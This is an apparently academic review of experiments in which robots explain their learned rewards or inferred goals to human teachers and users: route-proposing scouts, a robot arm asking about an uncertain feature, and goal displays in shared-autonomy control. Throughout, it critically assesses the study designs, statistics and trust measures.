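The scouts always propose the routes that are best under their current weights. They could instead propose the routes on which people's answers would teach them most. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the scouts tend to be least sure about those routes, and proposing them could mislead people about what the scouts value and make the scouts seem unreliable.

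The proposals therefore give the commander implicit feedback before any explanation. If all three routes go straight past suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see that the scouts have the wrong priorities. She also sees where the scouts go afterwards. The screen also shows a running score for each goal, next to a panel with the commander's own weights (Gao, 2022, *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration*).

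### What each group saw

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One of them saw proposals without any reasons:

| Group | What came with each proposed route |
|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route drawn on the map, and a sentence saying that the scout proposes to take it |
| Brief explanation | The same, plus the route's main benefit, for example that it is among the best 1% of sampled routes for saving time |
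| Full explanation | The brief explanation, plus a panel describing the route's costs as well, for example that the scout wants to save time at the expense of exploration and gold, and how the scouts' weights were changing |

The brief explanation justifies an action by naming a goal but gives no weights. The commander may infer from this that the scouts value that goal. Only the full explanation covers the learned reward directly, so it comes closer to an explicit reward explanation.

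The software built both kinds of explanation from templates filled with information about the map, the scouts' plans and their current weights. Some templates, for example, described an alternative to the route, and some named a target. After every round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the proposals and explanations. From these ratings, the software tracked which templates a person preferred using a hidden Markov model, which estimates something unobserved from a series of observations.

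The software also shortens messages that repeat what a scout has already explained. Yuan and colleagues call the short version "ritualized", after a process researchers have described in apes. A chimpanzee starting a play fight raises its arm to hit, and after enough repetitions the raised arm alone becomes an invitation to play. Similarly, a commander who has read a reason several times should need only a reminder.

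As a result, two people in the same group could read differently worded explanations. The experiment tests the whole adaptive system, so it can't show whether the shortening or the choice of templates helped. No group received full explanations that stayed the same length throughout.

### How well the scouts learned

Students at two Californian universities played in a web browser for course credit. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 later failed an attention check. Yuan and colleagues then removed 13 outliers, leaving 45 people in each group.

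They compared two sets of weights by ranking the goals in each and calculating Kendall's τ. Four goals form six pairs. Without ties, τ is the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
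|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate compared with the true weights (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change in this score from start to end | p = 0.007 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Average rounds of communication | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts' estimates improved in every group, but more when people read explanations. The difference appeared by a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds (F(2,132) = 19.09, p < 0.001), and lasted to the end (F(2,132) = 11.62, p < 0.001). The scouts' scores levelled off at the quarter mark. Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly, although a study with 45 people per group could easily miss a small difference.

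The scouts planned and learned the same way in all three groups, and they learned about the commander's goals only from which proposals she accepted or rejected. Explanations could therefore improve the scouts' estimates only by changing her answers. Because participants were randomly chosen to read explanations, this is good evidence that an explanation can improve a learned reward even when the person already sees the robots' plans and movements.

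The exclusions weaken the case somewhat. Yuan and colleagues identified outliers by their alignment scores, the same outcome they were comparing, and removed four people from the proposal-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group. Removing extreme scores reduces the spread of the data, which can exaggerate the statistical significance of a difference. The reported effect on the scouts is large enough that the exclusions alone seem unlikely to explain it.

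Kendall's τ also ignores the size of the weights, so scouts can rank the goals correctly and still choose the wrong routes. If the true weights are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, scouts that have learned 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 get a perfect score of 1. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the teams with explanations achieved more of what their commanders valued, and they leave the effect on task performance to future work. Even reward alignment was far from complete, since with τ at 0.5 and no ties, the scouts still had a quarter of the pairs of goals in the wrong order.

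### What the commanders knew

After every second proposal round, participants set four sliders to the weights they thought the scouts were using. Yuan and colleagues compared these answers with the scouts' actual estimates, again using Kendall's τ.

People who saw only proposals did not improve at this over the game (p = 0.776). People who read brief (p = 0.002) or full (p = 0.007) explanations did. Accuracy levelled off halfway through the game with full explanations and three quarters of the way through with brief ones.

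From the halfway point on, the full-explanation group knew the scouts' weights better than the proposal-only group did (p < 0.001 at every check). It also knew them better than the brief-explanation group did, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031). The brief-explanation group did better than the proposal-only group only at the end (p = 0.026). Yuan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for every test, so the comparisons involving brief explanations might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

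Comparing the groups' knowledge has a more basic problem. Suppose every commander ignored the scouts and set the sliders to her own weights, which were on her screen. Her score for understanding the scouts would then equal the scouts' score for understanding her. The final averages would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and explanations would seem to have taught people about the scouts, when the scouts had only moved closer to what people assumed.

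Copying can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had copied, people's knowledge would have differed clearly between groups after a quarter of the game, as the scouts' estimates did, but Yuan and colleagues report significant differences only from halfway. Copying also can't easily explain why full explanations did better than brief ones, since the scouts in those two groups learned about equally well. A reanalysis of the researchers' public data, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), could compare each person's score with the score they would have got by copying.

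The full-explanation group also played for about ten minutes longer than the brief-explanation group, over roughly the same number of rounds, so some of its advantage may come from spending more time on each proposal. Extra time is less likely to explain the scouts' better learning, because the brief-explanation group played for less than two minutes longer than the proposal-only group and its scouts still learned much more.

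### Better teaching without better knowledge

Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which help people interact with robots may not improve people's perception of how well the robots infer their values. "Perception" here means the accuracy of the slider answers. The paper doesn't report separate ratings of how well people felt the scouts understood them.

Brief explanations helped the scouts learn about as much as full ones did, but left people with a poorer idea of what the scouts had learned. If the commander only needs to keep answering proposals, brief explanations are the better choice because they take less time. But if she has to decide when the scouts are ready to work without her, she needs to know the weights they have learned. Otherwise she may stop teaching too early, or keep correcting a weight that is already right.

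Trust did not follow the pattern of either measure. Participants regularly reported how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm, and Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups, though they don't give the figures. They suggest people may have trusted the scouts anyway, because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes. Separate experiments on shared control treat trust as an outcome in its own right.

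### Why the answers improved

To explain the results, Yuan and colleagues argue that explanations help people understand the scouts' current weights, so people give better answers and the scouts learn more. Two of their findings fit this account poorly. The scouts had learned more by the first quarter of the game, before any significant difference appeared in people's knowledge of the scouts' weights. And full explanations increased that knowledge but didn't significantly improve what the scouts learned.

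The researchers offer two possible reasons for the second finding. People may have been too busy with the map and three scouts to use the extra detail. Or a limited understanding may have been enough to find the best combination of answers, since there were only eight. The timing is weaker evidence against the chain because people had answered the slider question only about twice by the first quarter, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

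A simpler explanation is that the reasons told people what the routes would achieve. The scouts' learning rule assumes that a commander judges a route by how well it serves each goal. But a blue line across a half-hidden map doesn't show whether the route saves much time compared with the alternatives. A commander who can't tell will sometimes reject routes that suit her, and the scouts will learn the wrong priorities from her answers. If she reads that the route is among the best 1% for saving time, she can judge it as the rule assumes.

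A participant can judge the scouts' proposals without knowing what the scouts have learned. Her own weights are on the screen, so she can accept routes whose stated benefit matches her largest weight and reject the rest. This shortcut should work well in the four of seven sets of weights where one goal dominates. The owner of a coffee robot has no panel listing her priorities, so the same kind of explanation might help her less.

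The experiment therefore supports explaining proposals more strongly than it supports stating a learned reward. To separate the two, one group could read only what a route would do, such as saving six moves and missing two gold bricks, while another read only the scouts' current weights. If the first group taught the scouts as well as people with full explanations did, knowing the learned reward would have added little.

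Because the researchers assigned the weights, they knew the right answer exactly and could measure the scouts' errors. But assigning the weights also removed some of the difficulty of real teaching. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, and an explanation could hardly change their minds while the correct weights stayed on the screen. The study therefore didn't test Kanwal and Tran's concern about constructed preferences.

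The proposal-only group also shows how little people may learn from watching, even when they see planned routes as well as actual movement. Yuan and colleagues take the group's lack of progress as a sign that people have difficulty understanding robots' intentions from behaviour alone. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one game, especially one that made it hard to learn by watching. Most of the map was hidden at first, a single route could serve several goals, and the scouts' weights changed as they learned, so earlier routes could reflect outdated weights. The scouts also did not select routes to distinguish one set of weights from another, whereas Huang and colleagues' software did this with highway scenes. Offering the commander two contrasting routes, one faster and one with more gold, might have revealed more even without an explanation.

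## Telling a teacher which feature the robot is unsure of

Yuan and colleagues' scouts explained their plans to people who only had to accept or reject a route. Someone who teaches a robot by guiding its arm has to produce a whole trajectory, and a message about the learned reward might help them decide what to demonstrate. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, released in May 2026 by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu of MIT, a robot names the feature it is unsure about and then asks for new demonstrations. The researchers tested this robot against one that shows its teacher a rollout, so the study compares explanation with observation during teaching.

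### Finding the neglected feature

Suppose the coffee robot's owner wants the cup to stay upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and a person sitting nearby. Guiding the arm with all four aims in mind is hard. In all four of her demonstrations she keeps the cup upright, but it passes the laptop at 10, 25, 40 and 55 centimetres. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

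Merker and colleagues describe this ambiguity with a separate β for each feature. Earlier models, including the one Fisac and colleagues used, have a single β for how reliably a person acts on her goals. Here the probability of a demonstration ξ is

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

where each β measures the attention the teacher paid to the corresponding feature. Attention and weight appear only as a product. A laptop weight of −5 with an attention of 0.1 therefore predicts exactly the same demonstrations as a weight of −0.5 with an attention of 1. If the attention is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about the weight.

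To find features the teacher may have neglected, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature tends to vary less when the teacher attends to it. Since a variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another, the software first simulates teachers who attend to every possible combination of features. It records how much each feature varies when these teachers attend to it and when they ignore it.

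The variance of the owner's four laptop distances is 375 square centimetres. Suppose simulated teachers who ignored the laptop were eight times as likely to produce a variance of that size as those who attended to it. If the owner was equally likely beforehand to ignore the laptop or attend to it, the probability that she ignored it is 8/9, or 89%. The robot makes this calculation for every set of features it might be missing and picks the most probable set.

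Features that nobody cares about, such as the cup's distance from an apple, also vary widely. When the scene contains irrelevant objects, the software uses a large language model to select the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and it drops the others. This saves the teacher from pointless questions, but a teacher with unusual priorities may never be asked about the feature she cares about.

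The variance test can also miss underspecified features. Merker and colleagues note that a feature can be underspecified because it stayed constant during training, for example when an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace. But a constant feature has low variance, which the test counts as a sign of careful teaching. In the first example, where the desk is empty, the laptop feature is 0 in every demonstration, so the robot would not ask about it.

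### Interpreting old and new demonstrations differently

After the robot has named the laptop and the owner has given more demonstrations, it has two sets of data, and it assumes that she attended to different features in each. It uses a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else in the first set, and reverses these in the second. It then looks for the single set of weights that best explains all the demonstrations.

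For example, suppose she keeps the cup upright in nine of her first ten demonstrations and well away from the laptop in five. She then gives three more while thinking only about the laptop. The cup stays well away from the laptop in all three but is upright in only one. If the robot pools the 13 demonstrations, the cup is upright in 77% of them and a safe distance from the laptop in 62%, so the extra demonstrations have weakened the robot's learned preference for an upright cup. If the low β is zero, the robot learns about the cup's angle only from the first ten demonstrations and about the laptop only from the last three, and the figures become 90% and 100%.

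The message can therefore help by changing what the teacher demonstrates and by giving the robot a reason to interpret her demonstrations differently. The second benefit doesn't require the new demonstrations to be better overall, and in this example they are worse in one respect.

Other robots have interpreted human input selectively without sending a message first. The robot in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) assumes that a person who pushes its arm wants to change one feature at a time. It infers which feature from the push and adjusts only that feature's weight. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate how well the features it knows explain each correction. They found that a robot that learns from every correction in the same way changes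 weights it should have left alone. Both methods infer a person's intention from her movement, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot tells her what to attend to and assumes that she complies.

The researchers first tested their method on simulated teachers, who gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five that addressed the features the robot asked about. The robot recovered the true reward better with this method than when it asked about randomly chosen features, though the size of the advantage depended on the feature. An underspecified feature doesn't always cause bad behaviour. For example, a robot whose teacher had neglected its height above the table already performed well, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often did well on height too.

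When the robot asked about a feature, these simulated teachers attended only to that feature. The weighting assumes teachers do this, so the simulations can't show whether real people do.

### Three ways of asking for help

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The researchers gave them the owner's four objectives from the example above and repeated these before each condition. Every participant went through all three conditions, in an order balanced across the group.

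| Condition | What participants received before demonstrating |
|---|---|
| Unguided | A request to show the robot how to move the mug |
| Rollout | One trajectory under the robot's learned reward, then the request |
| Explanation | A sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about, then the request, with an instruction to focus on that feature |

In each condition, participants practised once and then did two tasks. The underspecified feature was the distance to people in the first task and the distance to the laptop in the second. Participants gave three demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm by hand.

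For each person and task, the researchers added the three new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and trained a reward on the combined set. They then used the true reward, which counted all four objectives equally, to score the trajectories that the learned reward favoured. They normalised the score so that a change of 1 equalled the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

The average change in this score was −0.018 in the Unguided condition, −0.016 in Rollout and +0.021 in Explanation (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). Explanation did better than both other conditions (p < 0.001 for each), and watching a rollout was no better than receiving no guidance (p = 0.966). The effect is small, since the gap between Explanation and Rollout is less than 4% of the score's range. In the Unguided and Rollout conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on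 average.

### The gain depended on the weighting

These three figures don't come from the same learning procedure. The robot weighted the demonstrations by presumed attention only in the Explanation condition and treated all demonstrations alike in the other two. Merker and colleagues therefore also ran each procedure on the data from every condition:

| How the robot interpreted the demonstrations | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
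|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | −0.018 | −0.016 | −0.017 |
| Weighted by presumed attention | No significant difference from Explanation | No significant difference from Explanation | +0.021 |

The benefit of the explanation disappears without the weighting. The weighting raised the Explanation score by 0.038 (p < 0.001), as much as the whole gap between Explanation and the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though the trend still favoured Explanation.

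With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the weighted comparison doesn't show that the three sets of demonstrations were equally good. Still, the unweighted scores are almost identical, so there is no sign that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn more from people who heard the explanation. The paper claims that explanations lead people to give more informative demonstrations, but its data support this only for a robot that also changes how it interprets those demonstrations.

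Merker and colleagues reply that the explanation justifies the weighting. A robot that has just asked its teacher to focus on the laptop has reason to assume that she did. A teacher who received no guidance or watched a rollout may have focused on any of the four features, so a robot that assumed she had focused on a particular one would be guessing.

Participants' own reports of what they emphasised support this reply. Each column covers 24 cases, two tasks for each of 12 people:

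| What participants emphasised | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the underspecified feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| That feature and others | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Only other features | 4 | 9 | 1 |

After watching a rollout, people missed the underspecified feature completely in nine cases, compared with four when they had no guidance. They were trying to work out what the robot didn't understand from a single movement, which can look wrong in more than one way. With the weighting, the robot in those nine cases would have learned about one feature from someone who was thinking about another, such as how to treat the laptop from someone thinking about the cup.

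The reply is a good defence of the whole method, in which the message and the weighting work together, but it doesn't justify all of the difference in how the researchers treated the conditions. Half of the weighting doesn't depend on the message. The robot gives the original demonstrations less weight on the laptop feature because their distances from the laptop varied so much, and it measured that variation before it contacted the teacher. A robot that shows a rollout could discount those demonstrations for the same reason, yet in the main comparison it treated them like any others.

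A fairer test would let the robot discount the original demonstrations in every condition, but assume that the new ones had a focus only when the teacher had received an explanation. The robot in the Rollout condition could also try to infer its teacher's focus from her movements, as the earlier robots did from pushes. If either change removed most of the difference between conditions, the explanation itself would account for less of the improvement.

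### What people did differently

The explanation affected how people moved the arm, but it hardly changed the average value of the feature it named. Participants kept the mug an average of 0.418 from the person after an explanation, compared with 0.412 in Unguided and 0.393 in Rollout, on a scale where higher values mean a greater distance. For the laptop, the figures were 0.380, 0.378 and 0.360.

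After an explanation, participants treated the other features much less uniformly. In the task about people, the standard deviation of their average distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in Unguided and 2.8 times as large as in Rollout. The uprightness of the mug also varied more. Participants seem to have been less careful about the objectives the robot hadn't mentioned, as the weighting assumes. This may also be why the explanation didn't help a robot that treated all demonstrations alike, since it took the less careful demonstrations as evidence that the other objectives mattered less.

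More surprisingly, participants also differed more on the feature the robot had named. For the distance to the person, the standard deviation was 0.099 after an explanation, compared with 0.022 in Unguided and 0.031 in Rollout. Merker and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the message. Some participants who heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop tried to show it a safe working distance and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others moved as far away as they could. This difference is not visible in the averages, but each robot has to learn from its own teacher's interpretation.

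The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour to the message. The robot could also state the weight it currently gives the feature. If it says "I don't yet try to avoid the laptop", the owner can correct the error, but if it says "I am uncertain about the laptop", she has to guess what it needs. The study included no messages that stated the current weight.

### Workload and preference

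Merker and colleagues expected explanations to make teaching less demanding, because the teacher no longer has to diagnose the problem herself. Average workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100, was 28.1 in Unguided, 28.3 in Rollout and 25.6 in Explanation, with no significant effect (p = 0.48). Demonstrations took about the same time in all three conditions. Participants guided the same arm through the same task the same number of times, so their physical effort was unlikely to differ much. The researchers suspect that explanations would reduce the number of demonstrations a teacher needs, but the study fixed that number at three.

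Five participants liked the explanation best, five the rollout and two no guidance. Those who chose the rollout liked having a specific movement to repair, and one found it easiest to give the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory." Those who chose the explanation liked knowing where to direct their effort, and one said it saved her from "trying to do several things at once." One of the two who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to think harder about how to convey the correction.

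The even split is interesting because the rollout had misled so many people about what the robot lacked. A teacher can enjoy correcting a path she can see without noticing that she is correcting the wrong thing.

### Questions instead of demonstrations

In October 2026 the same researchers applied the idea to teachers who choose between two trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports a study with 12 participants in which the robot either did or did not name the feature it was uncertain about before asking its questions. The study also varied the robot's starting belief. In one version, the robot took this belief directly from the flawed demonstrations. In the other, it kept what it had learned from them about well-covered features but treated the underspecified feature's weight as unknown, so its questions concentrated on that feature.

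Both changes improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Naming the feature alone helped about as much as improving the starting belief alone. Naming the feature also reduced workload, from about 25 to about 17 on the same index, and made the questions easier to answer. Choosing between two videos takes almost no physical effort, which may have made a reduction in mental effort easier to detect than when people had to move an arm.

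This study has the same difficulty as the earlier one. When the robot names the laptop, it also assumes that each answer depends only on the laptop, so the explanation changes both the person's answers and how the robot interprets them. The analysis doesn't separate these two effects. The study also has no condition in which people watch the robot act on what it has learned. They see pairs of trajectories that the robot selected for its questions, and both may differ from what it would do.

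In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, when one feature was underspecified, asking someone to focus on it improved the reward over the first few questions and then made it worse. Answers that concern only the laptop teach the robot to avoid it, but not how much path height or spilled coffee should count in comparison. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grows, the others shrink. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but don't specify when.

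### Limits of the comparison with watching

The robot-arm study measures the effect of a particular message under favourable conditions. In the Explanation condition, the robot asked participants to focus on the feature it had named. A group given the same instruction without any mention of the robot's uncertainty would show whether people benefit from knowing something about the robot's reward or just from having one thing to concentrate on. The researchers told participants in the Rollout condition to focus on whatever the robot seemed not to understand, but these participants had to identify it themselves.

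Merker and colleagues gave participants their objectives so that differences in what people wanted wouldn't obscure the effect of guidance. Because every participant was told to care about all four features, the study couldn't test whether the method distinguishes a feature that a teacher neglected from one she doesn't care about, which is one of its main purposes. In a home, the message might remind an owner of something she had forgotten to teach, which would make it more useful than it was in the study. She might also feel pressed to demonstrate a preference she doesn't have. The researchers propose that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

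The message also always named the correct feature, because the researchers chose the feature themselves instead of relying on the variance test. A wrong message could direct the teacher's attention to the wrong feature and lead the robot to distrust good demonstrations of that feature. An experiment would need a condition with incorrect explanations to measure these effects.

Watching, by contrast, was unlikely to help. Participants saw one rollout per task, and nobody had chosen it to expose the underspecified feature. Huang and colleagues' software might have chosen one that did. A single rollout also couldn't show participants how their teaching changed the robot's behaviour over time, which Habibian and colleagues describe as the source of the implicit feedback people get while teaching. Gu and colleagues' participants, who benefited from watching, saw five rollouts after every round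 of teaching.

The order of the tasks may have biased the results the other way, making watching look better than it was. Each condition used the same two features in the same order, so someone who had already heard the explanations could guess what the robot lacked when she later watched a rollout. The researchers adjusted for whether a condition came first, second or third, but that doesn't remove an effect that depends on which condition came before.

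The message conveyed very little of the learned reward. It named one uncertain feature and gave no weights, so participants could follow it without knowing whether the robot avoided the laptop slightly or not at all. The study also didn't test what they knew about the weights. Its results therefore don't show whether a fuller description of the reward would help a teacher more or mainly add to her workload, as complete explanations did in Sanneman and Shah's experiments.

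No participant received both an explanation and a rollout, so the study can't show what an explanation would add for an owner who can already watch her robot move. Participants' comments suggest that the two might complement each other, because the rollout gave people a path to correct and the explanation showed which part needed correcting.

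## Displaying the inferred goal during shared control

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick in shared autonomy, the robot infers which object they are reaching for and helps move the arm there. The person is already watching the arm, so researchers can measure what displaying the inferred goal adds by comparing trials with and without the display while keeping the rest of the robot the same. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 25 participants.

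### How steering changes the guess

At every moment, the robot blends two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the person's joystick command, u_r is the robot's own command, which points towards the object it thinks she wants, and α is the robot's share of control. The share grows with the robot's confidence. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, introduced the controller and capped α at 0.8, so that the person can always push back. Their version scores each object g as

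c(g) = 0.3 (u_h · u_g) + 0.7 e^(−d(g))

where u_g is the direction from the robot's hand to the object and d(g) is the distance. The product u_h · u_g is 1 when she steers straight at the object and shrinks as she steers away from it. The object with the highest score becomes the inferred goal.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner wants a cup 40 centimetres from the robot's hand, and a glass stands 30 centimetres away, 45 degrees to one side. If she steers midway between them, the cup scores 0.75 and the glass 0.80 (with distances in metres), so the robot helps her towards the glass. If she steers straight at the cup, the cup scores 0.77 and the glass 0.73, and the robot switches to the cup.

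The formula does not depend on a display, so a display can improve the robot's guess only by changing how she steers, for example by showing her that the robot has picked the glass.

In the 2026 study, the robot found objects with a camera on its hand, and the controller worked the same way whatever the participant saw or heard:

| Condition | What the participant received besides the arm's movement |
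|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing |
| Sparse visual | A box around the inferred goal, on a tablet showing the scene |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidate objects, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the inferred goal whenever it changed |
| Rich spoken | The name and confidence score of every object above 40% |

Each participant used all five versions in both tasks, in random order, and also steered the arm without help. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked up a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can, in that order, from a cluttered table and dropped each into the right recycling bin.

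### What the message added

The researchers measured how much of the time the inferred goal matched the intended one, and how often the inferred goal switched during a trial. Both differed between conditions (p < 0.001 throughout):

| Measure | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with the right goal | F(4,96) = 8.15 | F(4,96) = 20.89 |
| Switches of inferred goal | F(4,96) = 18.56 | F(4,96) = 9.49 |

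Compared with no feedback, every display raised the share of time with the right goal and reduced switching. The displays did not differ significantly from one another. A rough estimate from the F values is that, setting aside stable differences between people, the condition accounts for about 25% of the variation in matching in the shelving task and 47% in the sorting task. For switches, it accounts for about 44% and 28%.

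Belsare and colleagues treat switches as a measure of corrective input, but a robot that sticks to the wrong object throughout never switches. The drop in switching is a good result here because matching also improved. The paper reports no completion times, so it's unclear whether people finished sooner.

This is some of the best evidence that a message adds something beyond what people learn from visible behaviour. The robot interpreted the joystick the same way with and without a display, so the gain can't come from a different learning rule, whereas in the robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues it could.

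An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) had 10 people steer a robot arm towards a green cube, with and without a screen showing the probability the robot assigned to each object. The algorithm was the same in both conditions, but people needed less joystick input when they could see the probabilities (p < 0.005). In an online version, 25 people were also more willing to let the robot continue by itself when they could see the probabilities.

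Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot reads the joystick when a display is present. Their reasoning was that someone who can see that the robot has the right goal has little reason to keep pushing. The new rule therefore makes effort towards a goal costlier the more the robot already believes in that goal:

cost = change in distance to the goal + b(θ) · ‖a‖

Here b(θ) is the probability the robot gives to goal θ, and ‖a‖ is how hard the person pushes. Suppose the robot gives 90% to a fork and 10% to a spoon, and she pushes with a strength of 1 in a direction that brings the arm equally close to both. Under the old rule, which penalizes effort equally for every goal, the push doesn't change the robot's belief. Under the new rule, the penalty is 0.9 if she wants the fork and 0.1 if she wants the spoon. This multiplies the odds of the spoon over the fork by about 2.2, so the robot's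 belief in the fork drops to 80%.

In another study with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, participants gave the least input when the robot combined the display with this rule. As in Merker and colleagues' study, some of that reduction may come from how the robot interprets people, so only the comparison that keeps the algorithm the same isolates the display's effect on people.

### Could the movement have said as much?

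The robot in these experiments moved efficiently, which can make its goal hard to infer from its path. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to steer towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. They paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly in 54% of trials, barely better than guessing.

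The researchers then had the robot favour movements that someone heading for the inferred target would be much more likely to make than someone heading for the other target. This made the robot bend its path away from the other target early on. People now named the inferred target correctly in 96% of trials, or 99% when the robot exaggerated more. Some of these answers may not reflect what the movement conveyed, since a participant who just named her own target would be right whenever the robot had inferred it correctly.

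In a second experiment, with 15 people and a real robot arm, legible movement reduced joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Some participants in the screen experiment found the strongest version too assertive. A box on a tablet doesn't require the robot to take a detour, although the person has to look at it. Liu and colleagues also warn, though they didn't test this, that legible movement could make a confident wrong guess harder to resist, because the robot would push more distinctly towards the wrong object.

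Neither study compared a display with legible movement. Belsare and colleagues therefore found a benefit only over ordinary assistance, and their message might have helped less if the robot had moved more legibly.

### Why more detail didn't help

The rich displays included everything in the sparse ones, plus the robot's alternatives and its confidence in them. Most of this extra information doesn't change how someone should steer. A user who wants the cup can relax if the robot has picked it. If the robot has picked the glass, she should steer harder towards the cup, whether the robot's confidence in the glass is 60% or 90%.

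Reading the extra information also takes attention away from the arm, much as complete reward explanations raised workload in Sanneman and Shah's experiments. Participants' favourite conditions suggest that this cost depended on the scene:

| Favourite condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
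| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |

In the simpler shelving task, about half of the participants preferred to see all the scores. In the sorting task, where the table was cluttered and there were more alternatives, most of them no longer wanted that detail. One participant who had liked the numbers during shelving said of sorting, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

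Speech made the problem worse. People can choose when to look at a box, but they hear a spoken list of probabilities while they are steering, and the system's guess may change before the list ends. A few people preferred brief spoken updates because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

These are preferences, and the objective measures showed no significant difference between rich and sparse displays. The study had only 25 participants, so this doesn't prove the displays worked equally well, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from the extra detail in similar tasks.

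A detailed display could matter more when the robot needs help or when the right object isn't among the goals it can infer. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) argues that a robot that is still learning should show the alternatives it is considering and ask for guidance when it is unsure. In the study, 10 participants taught a robot while playing a distracting game, and they taught most efficiently when a headset showed the likely goals and a wristband buzzed when the robot was unsure. But every condition included some feedback, so the study can't show what the feedback added to watching the robot.

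In one task of the 2025 experiment by Belsare and colleagues, a comparison robot represented two objects but not the one behind them, which participants had to grasp. It kept pulling towards those two, and people did better with the joystick alone. One participant thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". With a sparse display, this person would have seen a wrong guess that better steering seemed able to fix. A rich display would have shown that the target had no box, so the robot couldn't infer it however the person steered. The 2026 study didn't include this situation because the researchers had trained the object detector on the objects in the tasks.

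### Trust as a separate outcome

People's trust in a robot doesn't always match whether it has the right goal, so higher trust doesn't necessarily mean better alignment. Belsare and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each condition. In the sorting task, the sparse visual display scored 5.52, compared with 4.56 without feedback (p = 0.033 after correction for multiple tests). No other display raised trust significantly in either task.

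These results give only weak support to the researchers' conclusion that the effect on trust depends on the task as well as the display. In the shelving task, the sparse visual display raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28, almost as much as in sorting. Only one of the two increases was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that they differ.

The ratings also don't show whether people trusted the robot at the right times. A good display should make people more willing to let go when the robot's guess about their goal is right and quicker to intervene when it is wrong. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that their display did both, but their reported tests establish only that people let go more.

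Trust can also rise when a robot explains nothing. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simulated search of 40 sites, some with gunmen. At each site, a robot advised the participant whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Deploying the vehicle took about 15 seconds, but meeting a gunman without it meant losing health. Participants decided how to weigh health against time, and the robot could infer their weights from whether they took its advice.

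Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One assumed that the participant shared its weights. Another learned the participant's weights and used them to predict her choices, but still gave advice based on its own. The third adopted the weights it had learned. In an experiment with 24 people, the robot started with no information about what people typically want:

| | Assumed shared weights | Learned but kept its own | Adopted learned weights |
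|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, out of 100 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

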